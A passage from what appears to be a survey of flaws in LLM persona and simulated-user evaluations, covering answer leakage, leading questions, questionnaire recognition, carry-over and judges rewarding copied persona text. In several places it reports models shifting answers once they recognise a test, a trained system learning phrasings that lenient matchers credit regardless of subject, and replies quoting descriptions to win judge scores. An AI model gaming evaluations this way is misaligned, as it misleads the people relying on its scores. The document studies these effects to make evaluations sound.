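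Hiding titles also doesn't stop simulated users from accepting recommendations too readily. Nair and colleagues say that real users reject nearly half of the films they are offered, while simulated users tend to accept most of them. This makes the recommender look better than it is, even without leakage.

### Replacing the simulated user's replies

Software can search a conversation for a film title, but most secrets don't have such a recognisable form. Ghoroghchian and colleagues faced this problem with ambiguous database requests. When a system asks how many "top earners" to list, a simulated user with access to the correct query might reply, "Ten, sorted by the base_salary column, and leave out the blanks." A real user would probably just say "ten". The extra detail helps the tested system succeed and so inflates its score.

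Their simulated user has two parts. A "matcher" decides which of the request's known ambiguities a question is about, and a "responder" writes the reply. Either can leak. The responder may say too much, as in the example. The matcher may count a question as covering an ambiguity the system never asked about, and the responder then answers that as well.

The team estimated the responder's leak as the tested system's success rate with the original replies minus its success rate with stored clarifications. With Alibaba's Qwen3-14B as the simulated user, the estimate ranged from −0.4 to 7.0 percentage points across six datasets.

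They also tested this method on a known leak by comparing responders that could read the correct query with responders that could not. Access to the query raised the estimate by as much as 7.1 points. The increase was statistically clear in six of the ten combinations of dataset and model, so the method can detect leaks, but it can miss a small leak or one in a small dataset.

The estimate depends on two assumptions:

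- **The matcher is nearly right.** The replacement leaves the matcher alone, so it doesn't count any help the matcher gives. Ghoroghchian and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting error. If a perfect matcher would have changed what happened in 5% of conversations, the estimate is off by at most 5 percentage points.
- **The stored replies are what an ideal user would say.** If they are unusually terse, a normal, helpful reply will look like a leak.

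### Showing the system the wrong request

The team tested the matcher by showing the system a request from a different database, while the simulated user kept the original request and its hidden meaning. The system might ask what counts as "earnings" when the simulated user wants a list of late trains. Its questions should hardly ever address a real ambiguity, so if the matcher often gives them credit, it is too lenient.

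The measure is the share of the request's ambiguities that the matcher credits. On a dataset called AmbiQT, where each request has one ambiguity, Qwen3-14B credited 9.9% of them and Google's Gemma 3 27B credited 70.9%. A fixed rule that matches key terms credited 13.1%, which gives an idea of how often a question meant for another request is relevant by luck:

credit with the wrong request = undeserved credit + lucky hits.

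If the fixed rule estimates the lucky hits correctly, about 58 of Gemma's 71 percentage points were undeserved. On the same dataset, the tested system succeeded 69.3% of the time with Gemma as the user and 57.7% with Qwen. A developer who saw only the success rates might well prefer the simulated user that leaks more. But the two models also write replies differently, so it isn't clear how much of the 11.6-point difference came from leakage.

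A low result doesn't prove that the matcher is strict. On another dataset, AmbiTab-Bird, Gemma credited less than 1% of the ambiguities when the system had the wrong request, but 74.1% when a script alternated between "Could you clarify what you want?" and "Please elaborate." Gemma apparently rejected specific questions about the wrong subject but accepted vague ones that could be about anything, so an evaluator should test the matcher with both kinds of question.

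It is also hard to go from the wrong-request result to the amount of leakage in a normal test, where the system sees the right request and asks different questions. The paper's theorem covers systems that, with probability p, choose their next question without regard to the request. If the system can ask up to B questions, then the leakage in the two cases differs by at most

2 × (1 − p^B).

If p is 0.9 and the system can ask three questions, the limit is 2 × (1 − 0.729), or 0.54, on a scale from 0 to 1. The limit is tight only for a system that ignores the request almost completely, which would make it useless in practice. The wrong-request test is therefore good for finding a careless matcher and for comparing simulated users, but much less helpful for deciding how many points to subtract from a normal score.

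Training can make the problem worse. The team trained a system to ask better questions, using the fixed rule as its simulated user. When they then gave the system wrong requests on AmbiQT, Gemma's credit rose from 70.9% to 82.0%, while the fixed rule's rose only from 13.1% to 16.8%. The system had probably learned phrasings that Gemma accepts regardless of the subject, even though it never trained with Gemma.

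### Tasks that invite the evidence without naming the trait

The wording of a task can also reveal hidden information. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this when they write the tasks for *MEMAUDIT*, which tests whether an AI assistant's long-term memory retains an accurate picture of its user. A leak there would inflate the memory system's score.

They created 50 simulated users, each with 31 hidden facts about skills, knowledge, past experiences, self-image and preferred ways of getting help. Each fact has its own task, which asks for ordinary help with a related subject. For a user who likes blunt feedback, the task might be "Help me improve my cover letter." The user can then complain that the assistant is being too polite, and the assistant has to notice the preference. "Give me blunt feedback on my cover letter" would reveal it from the start. A separate model, which sees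 only the wording of the task, rejects or rewrites any task that gives the fact away.

After a user's tasks are finished, another model tries to reconstruct each hidden fact from the assistant's memory, and a model judge grades the result from 0 to 1. The average across the five categories of facts was only about 0.6 when the reconstructing model could read the entire memory, and lower when it could read only the five entries that the memory system retrieved for each fact. The assistants completed nearly all the tasks even with no memory, so an evaluator who looked only at task success would have learned almost nothing about memory.

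Ma and colleagues also look for the cause of a low grade, since the memory isn't always the problem. The task may have given the user no reason to mention the fact, the assistant may never have approached the subject, or the user may have said too little about it. They attribute the low grade to the memory only if the conversation contained enough evidence.

Their checks are much better at catching a simulated user who says too little than one who says too much. The simulated user's behaviour depends on the hidden facts, and nothing in the wording of a task stops it from announcing, "I always prefer blunt feedback." The memory system could then get full marks by saving that sentence. The model that screens the tasks would miss this because it isn't given the conversation, and the search for causes would miss it because it skips every case graded 0.75 or higher, which would include these giveaways.

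Evaluators could screen the conversations behind the high grades in the same way, and report the memory's results separately for facts the user stated outright and facts the assistant had to infer. Real people sometimes say exactly what they want, and a good memory should keep that too. Such a statement counts as a leak if the evaluator claims that the system can work out what users are like, but not if the claim is only that it can remember what they say.

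## Can the question or the earlier conversation tell the model what to say?

Both the question and the earlier conversation can cue the model's answers, even when no secret information is revealed. If a question assumes the persona, the model only has to go along with it. If the questions obviously come from a personality test, the model may give the answers that look good. In a long conversation, it can copy its earlier answers.

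### Questions that take the persona for granted

Suppose an evaluator has instructed a model to be Voldemort and wants to know whether it now treats the ordinary AI assistant as someone else. The evaluator could ask in either of these ways:

- **Leading:** "Lord Voldemort, what do you think of the AI assistant who serves you?"
- **Open:** "Briefly, what is your relationship to the default AI assistant role?"

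The leading question, an invented example, includes the character's name and the idea that the assistant is his servant, so a model with no persona could answer convincingly by accepting both. The open question comes from Personascope, the test suite of Berczi and colleagues, and doesn't mention the character or the assistant's role.

Several of their early findings collapsed when they replaced leading questions with open ones. They published three comparisons, in which each score is the share of replies that fit the description:

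| What the probe counted | Leading wording | Open wording |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that treated the assistant as a subordinate aide | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Replies in which Voldemort explained away modern knowledge in character | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Replies that admitted to playing a role | 0.95 | 0.45 |

The first result came entirely from the wording, so the leakage through the question was 0.80. The second came only partly from the wording. In that probe, the model writes a short Python program in character, then answers a follow-up question about whether its knowledge of Python after 1991 has limits. A reply counts if it keeps Voldemort's voice and claims the knowledge as his own. One fine-tuned version replied that it must have mastered Python on its travels.

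In the third probe, the leading wording would have made the persona look weaker. The suite's measure of how firmly a model holds its identity uses one minus the rate at which the model admits to role-playing. The leading version would have contributed 0.05 to that measure, and the open version contributes 0.55. Most of the study's scores come from only eight samples each, so the sizes of the differences are rough, but a fall from 0.80 to zero is hard to explain by chance. Berczi and colleagues now use the open wording for all their main results.

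A leading question can fairly test whether a Voldemort chatbot responds well to users who address it by name, but not whether the model takes itself to be Voldemort without a reminder. An easy check is to ask the same model the leading question with no persona. If it answers as Voldemort just as readily, the question is enough to produce the in-character answer.

### Recognising a personality test

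A neutrally worded question can still give a hint if the model recognises where it comes from. The best-known evidence is from Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*. They gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of different sizes, with a new context for each batch. These are GPT-4's average scores, from 1 to 5, without any persona:

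| Trait | One question at a time | 20 at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 |

Every trait moved in the direction most people find attractive, by an average of 1.20 standard deviations of human scores. The batch size alone doesn't prove that recognizing the survey caused this, because a model that sees 20 questions at once can also match its answers to one another. But when Salecha and colleagues told GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five survey and then asked just one question, the effect was about the same as asking five questions together. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could also identify the source of five randomly chosen questions as a personality survey more than 90% of the time.

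Such a shift can raise or lower a fidelity score, depending on whom the model is playing. In an invented example, one person scores 4.4 on agreeableness and another scores 2.8, and the model's score for both moves from 3.64 to 4.41 once it recognises the test. Under the distance formula from Twin-2K-500, its accuracy rises from 0.81 to nearly 1.00 for the first person and falls from 0.79 to 0.60 for the second. A sample of mostly highly agreeable people would therefore make the model look more faithful, even though its answers reflected no new information about them.

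These experiments date from 2023, and newer models have better knowledge of the questionnaires. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on four common questionnaires. When asked which trait or value each item measures, the models averaged 0.94, where 1 is perfect, and GPT-5 scored 1.00. Guessing would score about 0.2 on the Big Five Inventory. The models could also adjust their answers to produce a given score. When the prompt named a target score for an item, GPT-5 missed it by only 0.10 points on average, while random answers would miss by 1.7 to 2.2, depending on the scale.

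Much of this may come from understanding the wording of the items, without remembering the questionnaire. Anyone who knows English can see that "is talkative" is about extraversion. When Han and colleagues asked models to reconstruct items from only the questionnaire's name and the item number, the average similarity to the real text was 0.31, no better than the 0.32 that a plain definition of the trait would get. GPT-5 reached 0.56 and filled in a missing keyword 79% of the time, so it has probably memorised some of the text. The source of the knowledge hardly matters for a persona test, because either way the model can work out from a single item what the evaluator is measuring.

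Han and colleagues didn't test whether models that know how to steer a score do so while playing a persona. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* contains a hint that they may. It compares models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The tuning strengthened the expected pattern of answers on the original items of a values questionnaire, but not on versions with fewer clues to the value being measured.

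Recognition can't explain all the niceness, however. In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) gave five models personas such as "antagonistic" or "unconscientious" and put each survey question in a separate conversation. The models also wrote essays, social media posts and chat replies in character, which GPT-4o judged. They had trouble staying antagonistic or careless in both the survey and the writing. Reusens and colleagues attribute this to social desirability bias too. If they are right, disguising the questionnaire will only partly fix the problem, because models also tend to soften unpleasant characters when nothing looks like a test.

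Evaluators can also ask the model whether the conversation is a test or a real deployment. Personascope includes this question, with "unclear" as a third option, but doesn't count the answers towards its main scores. The question should be asked in a separate copy of the conversation, because it puts the idea of a test into the context.

### Earlier answers in the same conversation

A questionnaire usually asks about each trait several times, and evaluators check whether the answers agree. If they do, the persona seems to have a stable trait. But a model that can see its earlier answers can stay consistent by copying them.

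Suppose a persona is described only as a night-shift nurse. The description doesn't indicate whether she likes parties, so the model answers "disagree" to that item more or less by chance. The next item is whether she is the life of the party. With "disagree" already in the context, the consistent reply is to disagree again, and so on through the extraversion items. In another run the first answer might be "agree" and the rest would follow it, so each run would look like a coherent person, but with a different personality.

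A common measure of internal consistency is Cronbach's alpha. For k items with an average correlation of r between them, its standardised form is

alpha = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r).

With ten items and an average correlation of 0.2, alpha is 2 ÷ 2.8, or 0.71, which is barely adequate. If copying raises the average correlation to 0.5, alpha becomes 5 ÷ 5.5, or 0.91, which most researchers would call excellent.

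This copying may not show up in the average scores. *Limited Ability of LLMs to Simulate Human Psychological Behaviours* (2024) cites an earlier test of GPT-3.5 on a values questionnaire, in which access to previous answers made no significant difference to the aggregate scores. This would be expected if answers drift up together in some runs and down together in others, because the drifts would cancel out in the averages but still show up in the correlations between items.

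Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of visible answers more directly in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*. They gave models reworded versions of the same questionnaires many times, with and without the earlier turns, and measured how much the answer to each question varied between runs. When the earlier turns were visible, the four models above 50 billion parameters answered more consistently and the 19 smaller ones much less consistently. Perhaps small changes in wording alter an early answer, and a small model then carries the change through the rest of the questionnaire. A large model might settle on the same early answers each time. The experiment measured consistency between runs, not agreement between items, so it doesn't establish how much the models copied their earlier answers.

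The order of the questions matters for the same reason. If each question has a fresh context, the order can't affect the answers, because the model never sees it. Yuan (2026), in *The Dual Nature of LLM Persona*, had GPT-4o answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as American and Chinese-American personas, with the questions in various orders. Yuan then compared the five trait scores with the correlations within each simulated person's answers. Random ordering weakened the trait scores by 21%. The correlations lost 42% when the orders didn't match, but when the personas shared an order they recovered to 84%, ahead of the trait scores at 76%. These percentages appear to describe how well the trait scores and the correlations each distinguish the two groups.

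Yuan concludes that the correlations depend on the order of the questions and aren't a built-in property of the persona. Some of the collapse could come from how the correlations are calculated, since one person's 50 answers only yield correlations once somebody groups them, and a different order may change the groups. Either way, two simulated people may have similar patterns of answers mainly because they answered the questions in the same order.

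Leaving the earlier answers in can be reasonable, because human respondents also remember their earlier answers and try not to contradict them. If the claim is that a persona behaves like a person filling in a form, a single conversation is the fairer imitation. But the resulting consistency can't also serve as evidence that the persona description gave the model a stable personality.

### When a repeated question is not a retest

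A human retest like the one in Twin-2K-500 is informative because most people have presumably forgotten their exact answers by the second round. But a model that still has its first answer in the context can repeat it without having a stable opinion.

Kim, Im and colleagues (2026), in *PICON*, ran the repeated question both ways. Their automated interviewer asks a persona ten questions about basics such as birth year, work and children, follows up with 40 probing questions, and then asks the first ten again. They point out that this retest should be the easiest part of the interview, because the earlier answers are still visible. They therefore also put the ten questions to the same personas in a new conversation. The table shows the share of answers that matched, with ten personas in each group:

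| Personas | Same conversation | New conversation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive Persona | 0.98 | 0.82 | +0.16 |
| Twin-2K-500 | 0.95 | 0.79 | +0.16 |
| Nemotron | 0.93 | 0.84 | +0.09 |
| DeepPersona | 0.89 | 0.92 | −0.03 |
| Human Simulacra | 0.83 | 0.87 | −0.04 |
| Character.ai | 0.46 | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| Consistent LLM | 0.14 | 0.31 | −0.17 |
| OpenCharacter | 0.14 | 0.59 | −0.45 |

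When questions were repeated in the same conversation, the Twin-2K-500 personas matched the 63 human participants, who scored 0.94. (Some participants lost points by replying that they had already answered.) In a new conversation, about a fifth of the personas' answers changed, even though the questions were about basic facts.

The lower half of the table shows the opposite pattern. A visible answer doesn't help a model that loses track of a long conversation. The two groups at the bottom, both fine-tuned models, often gave replies unrelated to the question. The difference therefore combines the benefit of seeing the first answer with the disruption from the 40 questions in between. To separate them, an evaluator could keep the long conversation but delete the ten original answers before asking again.

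Retesting in a new conversation can also mislead. With randomness turned off, a model given the same prompt twice will give almost the same reply, however good or bad the persona is. Kim and colleagues also ran a version with randomness off and the questions shuffled. Five groups became slightly more consistent, but OpenCharacter fell from 0.59 to 0.40 and Consistent LLM from 0.31 to 0.15. Both settings changed at once, so we can't tell how much the shuffling contributed.

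Repeated self-descriptions can also hide a change in behaviour. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models kept describing themselves the same way throughout long conversations, but observer ratings of the most intense personas fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points. Ratings of mild personas moved by at most 0.3. A fidelity test that only repeated the questionnaire would have missed the decline.

### A persona carried by yes and no

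Copying between similar questions is easy to understand, but Feng and Radmard (2025) found in *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* that answers to nonsense questions can also carry a persona from one conversation to another.

The researchers first instructed a model to play one of two personas. One gave dangerous advice in a single area, such as medicine, finance or sport, and the other was well behaved. After the model had answered some questions where safety mattered, they asked it questions like "Would teaspoons whistle symphonies when magnets learn origami?" They recorded how strongly it leaned towards "yes" or "no" and selected the questions on which the two personas differed most.

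Next they opened a new context with no persona in it, only the selected questions and a "yes" or "no" after each. For every question they used whichever answer had been relatively more likely under the persona they wanted to transmit. The two versions of this context contained the same questions in the same order and differed only in the answers. Then came new safety questions. To see which way the model leaned, they compared the probabilities it gave to replies written in advance by each persona:

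lean = average log probability of the safe replies − average log probability of the dangerous replies.

They subtracted the lean that random yes-or-no answers produced, so a negative result means the dangerous persona's answers pushed the model towards dangerous advice.

In most cases, the collected answers shifted the model's advice. With Mistral Small 24B, the effect appeared in every area of advice and was largest for sport. Answers collected from a persona that was dangerous in one area typically affected the other areas too, so they conveyed a general character more than a topic. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were less consistent. Only the answers collected after medical advice reliably shifted every area, and financial advice hardly changed.

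Radmard also reports a puzzling reversal of the effect on Mistral when the team removed the persona instruction before asking the nonsense questions but left the dangerous advice in place. He suggests that the model may have taken on a defensive persona in response to the unexplained bad advice and passed that persona on.

The design exaggerates what would happen in an ordinary test. The team picked the most revealing questions and chose the answers by comparing the two personas, so a given "yes" may not be what the model would have said. They also measured shifts in probability, not how often a model gives dangerous advice.

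The main lesson for persona tests is that the order of experiments matters. If an evaluator runs a persona and then removes its description to get an empty-persona baseline in the same conversation, the baseline may be contaminated, because the earlier answers can keep the persona going. An overlap audit would miss this, since an answer about teaspoons does not resemble a question about medicine.

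### What the remedies cost

The most thorough remedy for carry-over is to ask each question in a fresh context. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) did this for 50 models and 45 questionnaires, so it is feasible on a large scale. However, every request must then include the persona description. With 290 personas, 1,000-word descriptions and a 60-item questionnaire, the number of requests rises from 290 to 17,400, and the models process 17.4 million words of description instead of 290,000. Developers can reduce this processing by storing the processed description and reusing it.

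Fresh contexts also remove earlier conversation that may help the model maintain a persona. Reusens and colleagues found that personas were more consistent when they had more context, and a persona built from sparse data may need a few turns to develop. Fresh contexts also don't hide the fact that the model is being tested. Each request in the 50-model study included the questionnaire's original instructions, and an item may reveal its purpose even without them.

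Shuffling takes fewer resources, because each run can stay in a single conversation. If the order changes between runs, the effects of particular orders tend to average out. The model can still copy from earlier in the conversation, but less systematically. Shuffling also needs several runs per persona to get a steady average, and it can blur real differences between personas, as Yuan's 21% drop suggests. It does little to stop the model from recognizing a test. Salecha and colleagues found about the same bias after shuffling and paraphrasing their items. Only rewriting every item in its negative form helped, cutting the bias by roughly half.

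Open wording removes the hint from the question, but the replies are harder to score. They need a human or model judge, which may be biased, whereas a formula can score multiple-choice answers. Free replies are also harder to compare with existing survey data, because the survey respondents answered the original questions.

For this reason it often makes sense to run both wordings and report both scores, though this roughly doubles the number of runs. Scores commonly change with wording even when nobody meant to lead the model. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several ways of measuring personality and found that self-report questionnaires were the most sensitive to changes in the prompt. In *Persona Non Grata* (2026), the format of multiple-choice tasks caused more instability than the randomness setting did, and different settings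 changed which personas came out best and worst. A developer might therefore have picked a different persona if the test had used another format.

The difference between a model's answers to two wordings of a question measures leakage only if both wordings ask about the same thing. "Do you enjoy crushing your enemies?" suggests more of the answer than "What do you enjoy?", but it also asks about a different subject. A model playing Voldemort faithfully could answer the second question by talking about snakes.

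## Do judges reward answers that repeat the persona description?

Judges probably do reward answers that repeat the persona description, although most of the evidence is indirect. A model judge with the description in its prompt usually scores the free-text answers to open questions. If an answer repeats phrases from the description, the judge can easily match them, even when the persona has had no other effect on the answer.

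### PersonaChat's rewritten profiles

Researchers encountered this problem before model judges were common. *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (Zhang, Dinan and colleagues, 2018) introduced PersonaChat, a collection of 10,907 conversations between paid online workers. Each worker received a profile of about five short sentences, such as "I like to ski" and "I hate Mexican food", and played that person in a chat with a stranger.

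The team worried that workers would repeat their profiles exactly or almost exactly, even when asked not to, so the chat software returned an error when someone tried to copy a profile into a message. A second group of workers also rewrote all 1,155 profiles without reusing their main words. They were allowed to change "My father worked for Ford" to "My dad worked in the car industry", but not to "My dad was employed by Ford".

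The programs being tested had to pick a speaker's real next message from 20 candidates, so random guessing would score 0.05. The speakers had seen only the original profiles.

| Program | Original profile | Rewritten profile | No profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 0.410 | 0.207 | 0.214 |
| Starspace | 0.491 | 0.322 | 0.318 |
| Profile Memory | 0.509 | 0.354 | 0.318 |
| Key-Value Profile Memory | 0.511 | 0.351 | 0.349 |

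The first program only matches shared words, giving more weight to rare ones. The original profile nearly doubled its score, but the rewritten profile didn't raise it, so the whole gain came from words that speakers had reused from their profiles despite the filter. Profile Memory learns which words tend to go together and searches the profile for relevant lines. With the rewritten profile, it kept 0.036 of its 0.191 gain, or about a fifth.

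These drops overstate the effect of repetition because the rewriting also removed information. One profile's "I have a computer science degree" became "I also went to school to work with technology", which could describe an electrician. The programs were also far weaker than today's language models, which would easily connect Ford with the car industry, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. Training on rewritten profiles may still be useful to developers. It raised Profile Memory's score from 0.302 to 0.354 on the rewritten profiles and from 0.473 to 0.509 on the originals. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the program had to learn more than word matching.

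### Naming a trait or acting on it

PersonaChat's programs scored well by choosing messages that shared words with the profile. A model that writes its own replies can put those words in. Suppose its description says "Nadia is cautious with money and dislikes taking risks", and the evaluator asks what she would do if a friend offered her a share in his new restaurant. Here are two invented replies:

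- **Naming the trait:** "I'm cautious with money and I dislike taking risks, so I'd have to think about it very carefully."
- **Acting on the trait:** "I'd ask who else has put money in and what happens if he closes by spring. Then I'd probably buy him a good set of knives instead."

The first reply nearly copies the description and doesn't say whether Nadia would invest. A judge with the description can confirm it phrase by phrase. The second reply shows caution, but the judge has to infer that someone who asks about closure and gives a small present instead is avoiding a risk. A good judge may make that inference and prefer the second reply. A hurried or weak judge may give the first reply full marks because it is obviously consistent with the description.

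Judges often see the persona description, so they can reward an answer for repeating it. The judge prompt in *From Memory to Behavior* (2026) contains a real person's profile and persona, with instructions to use them as the standard. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a judge that compares a line of dialogue with a reference, which can be the persona prompt, and returns 1 if they are consistent and 0 otherwise. When the reference is the persona prompt, a line copied from it will nearly always get a 1.

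Copying the persona description is a very safe way to get the point on a yes-or-no consistency score, but a remark about the weather would usually earn it too, since it is consistent with most personas. On a scale from 1 to 5, copying can score higher than a bland reply because the judge is looking for positive signs of the persona. The incentive to copy would be stronger still if developers used such a score as a training reward, since the model could learn to quote its description.

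### Recognising a persona by its vocabulary

In *Reach Into The CHOIR*, Wigler and Tsfasman (2026) measured how much profile language helps make a persona recognisable. They gave nine models five invented personas, each with a profile of 10,000 to 30,000 characters. The models answered 100 open prompts, such as "Name one meaning of life", with ranked lists of up to 25 items.

A simple classifier then predicted which persona had produced each set of answers. It converted the answers into embeddings and chose the persona whose average embedding on the other 99 prompts was closest, comparing only answers from the same model. It was right 32.3% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five personas. Accuracy by model ranged from 26% for GPT-4.1 to 40% for Gemini 3 Flash.

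Models whose answers were closer in meaning to the profiles also had more recognisable personas, with a rank correlation of 0.80. However, with only nine models, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.96. The correlation also doesn't prove that the borrowed language made the personas recognisable. A model that follows its instructions closely might both use more of the profile's language and act more like the persona in other ways.

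In a second, more informative check, the team removed the answers closest to the profile's wording, using three increasingly strict thresholds, and reran the classifier.

| Share of answers kept | Persona recognised |
|---|---|
| 100% | 32.3% |
| 97.8% | 31.8% |
| 91.6% | 30.3% |
| 63.4% | 28.4% |

After losing more than a third of the answers, the classifier kept about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing (8.4 of 12.3 points). Some of the drop could come from having less text, but that is probably not the main reason, because a similar classifier that identified the model instead of the persona fell only from 87.7% to 86.1%. Profile language therefore seems to explain some, but not most, of the recognition.

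This is encouraging, but unlike a judge, the classifier isn't given the profile and doesn't assess whether an answer suits the persona. A model could give each persona distinctive favourite topics unrelated to its profile, and the classifier would identify the personas just as well. The personas were also hard to recognise, so a modest amount of copying could matter more in a test where judges give nearly every reply a 4 or a 5.

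### Scoring the same reply twice

An evaluator can test what a judge is responding to by keeping the reply fixed and changing what the judge sees. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, did this with replies from four models playing eight personas on 180 discussion topics. The judge, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, rated each reply from 1 to 5 on style, tone and political stance, and the fidelity score was the average of the three ratings. In one run, the judge saw only the persona description and the reply. In the other, it also saw the post that started the discussion and any comment the reply was answering.

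shift = score with the discussion − score without it

The average shift was −0.123 for replies to the original post and −0.004 for replies to a comment. The second average is close to zero because it combines large shifts in opposite directions. Among replies to a comment, scores rose by 0.471 for an empathetic and motivational persona and fell by 0.463 for an empathetic but sarcastic one. The sarcastic persona's scores fell by 0.591 when it replied to the original post. These shifts are much too large to be random variation in the judge, since rerunning it without randomness changed the scores by at most 0.06.

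Olejnik interprets the large losses as a sign of brittle personas, but the judge scored the same words both times, so the shift can only come from how it read them. Perhaps a remark that sounds sarcastic by itself looks sincere next to the post it answers. In that case, the score with the discussion is more accurate, and the persona was weak all along. The argument could also have led the judge to give less weight to tone. Ratings from people who had read the whole discussion would help to decide between these explanations.

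The experiment doesn't measure copying, because the judge had the persona description in both runs. It would take only a small change to do so. The evaluator could give the judge the original description in one run and a PersonaChat-style rewrite in the other:

repetition bonus = score with the original wording − score with the rewritten wording

Suppose Nadia's first reply falls from 4.6 to 4.1 when the judge's copy of the persona description is reworded to "she saves carefully and avoids gambles", while her second reply stays at 4.2. The first reply's wording had earned it an extra 0.5, enough to rank it above the second. If the second reply's score had fallen too, the new description might have lost some of the original's meaning. However, this method mainly detects a preference for the exact words. A capable judge will recognize that "cautious with money" means much the same as "saves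 carefully", and may still give the first reply full marks for stating the trait.

### Would a more careful judge notice?

One possible remedy is to replace the overall score with several narrower ones. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* compares the two approaches. The overall judge reads the profile, the conversation and the reply, then gives a score from 1 to 5. The structured judge separately considers the reply's purpose, its treatment of the other person and its wording. For each, it chooses among a description that fits the persona, an unclear one and one that doesn't fit. The score is the average probability that the judge assigns to the fitting descriptions.

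The easy test set combines each reply with the right profile and with its opposite, such as high and low openness. The hard set has two wrong combinations for each right one, made by swapping in a profile or a reply from a different trait. In the table, "pairs" is how often the right combination beat a wrong one, with ties counting as half. "Beat both" is how often the right combination scored above both wrong ones.

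| Judge | Easy set, pairs | Hard set, pairs | Hard set, beat both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, overall | 70.9% | 58.3% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1, structured | 93.3% | 75.9% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5, overall | 85.9% | 71.7% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5, structured | 97.6% | 80.9% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5.4, overall | 98.5% | 78.9% | 44.6% |
| Human raters, overall | 99.6% | 90.5% | 75.0% |

The structured method is clearly better for the smaller models, but the last column exaggerates the difference because every tie counts as a failure. A judge that can only give whole numbers from 1 to 5 produces many ties, which is why Llama's 3.9% is far below the 33% it would get by guessing without ties. The structured score is a fine-grained probability, so it almost never ties. On pairs from the hard set, structured Qwen2.5 beats GPT-5.4's overall score by only two points. The human figures come from a sample of 50 groups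 per set.

None of this tests for copying, and copying would make both sets easier. A reply that said "I'm very open-minded and curious" would fit the high-openness profile and contradict the low-openness one, so a judge that only matched words would get the pair right. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a judge can avoid rewarding a reply that merely quotes the profile.

The structured judge would probably catch some copying. If a persona says "I'm a very agreeable person" and then bluntly refuses to help, the question about how it treats the other person should expose the contradiction. The judge is less likely to catch a persona that politely claims the trait and does nothing else. For high agreeableness, the fitting description of how the persona treats the other person is "warm, accommodating, and harmony-managing". A reply containing the words "warm" and "accommodating" could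 match that description as easily as it matches the profile.

Shin and colleagues instead score each sentence separately, after discarding those that express no trait, such as "What a whirlwind few weeks it's been!" To test their scorer, GPT-4o, they had six people compare 250 pairs of sentences and say which expressed more of a trait. The rank correlation between these judgments and GPT-4o's scores was between 0.67 and 0.76, depending on the trait. This is good evidence that GPT-4o recognises expressions of personality much as people do. But people would also say that "I'm an extrovert" expresses extraversion, so the agreement doesn't rule out that GPT-4o rewards answers that repeat the persona description.

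Sentence scoring alone may even favour copying. A sentence that names the trait is sure to count, while one that only shows it, such as "I booked a table for twelve", might be discarded because the trait isn't obvious. Hiding the persona description from the judge wouldn't prevent this, because the labels at the ends of the rating scale name the trait.

The results by task fit this concern. When GPT-4o played a close-minded person, 79% of its scored sentences were in the right band in interviews, compared with 26% in essays and 23% in social media posts. The interview questions used words closely linked to the trait, and a persona can agree that it avoids new ideas without writing an essay as a close-minded person would. However, the tasks also differ in other ways, and the essay topics had less to do with personality.

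Sentence scores are still useful for finding copied material because the evaluator can see which sentences earned the points, which an overall score doesn't show. Suppose four of a reply's six scored sentences are in the right band, and two of those four restate the description. Removing those two lowers the score from 4/6 (0.67) to 2/4 (0.50).

### Checks for copying

The most direct check is to remove the profile's language from the replies before judging them. It's better to delete whole statements than single words, since a judge can easily fill the gap in "I'm ___ with money". This reduces Nadia's first reply to a promise to think carefully and leaves her second intact. The evaluator should also delete the same amount of unrelated text from another copy of the replies, because shorter replies may get lower scores anyway. Deciding what to delete is difficult. A persona described as a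 nurse has good reason to mention patients, and a strict filter would remove much of what makes her convincing.

Another option is to hide the profile and ask the judge to pick it from several, as in masked matching. Human raters did a simple version of this for PersonaChat, choosing between two profiles after a conversation. They chose correctly 59% of the time when the Key-Value program hadn't used a profile and 81% when it had, but their ratings of its consistency rose only from 3.36 to 3.44 out of 5.

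Copying can also help a judge pick the right profile, because one repeated phrase may be enough to identify it. The wrong profiles should therefore include the same trait words. For Nadia, all five candidates could be cautious with money, but one might be saving for a house and another might have lost her savings in a bad investment. Repeating "I'm cautious with money" would then not help the judge, and a judge with no other evidence would be right 20% of the time.

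In a 2026 study of user simulators, Zhang and colleagues (a different team) did not show the judge the persona description. The judge scored open replies against a fixed rubric for each trait. The study's fixed-choice situations needed no judge, so copied phrases couldn't raise the score there.

For the study's famous people and characters, the personas' self-descriptions correlated at 0.62 with an online community's ratings, their fixed choices at 0.57 and their judged replies at 0.52. If the judge had heavily rewarded announced traits, the judged replies might have correlated more strongly than the fixed choices. Their correlation was weaker, which is mild evidence against a large effect in this test, though noise in the judge's scores could have hidden one.

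Human raters can provide a further check, but they may also reward copying. In *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, the human raters saw the target profile, as the model judge did. They did much better than GPT-5.4 on the hard set, but they weren't tested on copied replies. An evaluator could show the profile to one group of raters and withhold it from another, who would describe the speaker in their own words. If only the first group finds Nadia convincing, her replies may do little more than quote her description.

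### People state their traits too

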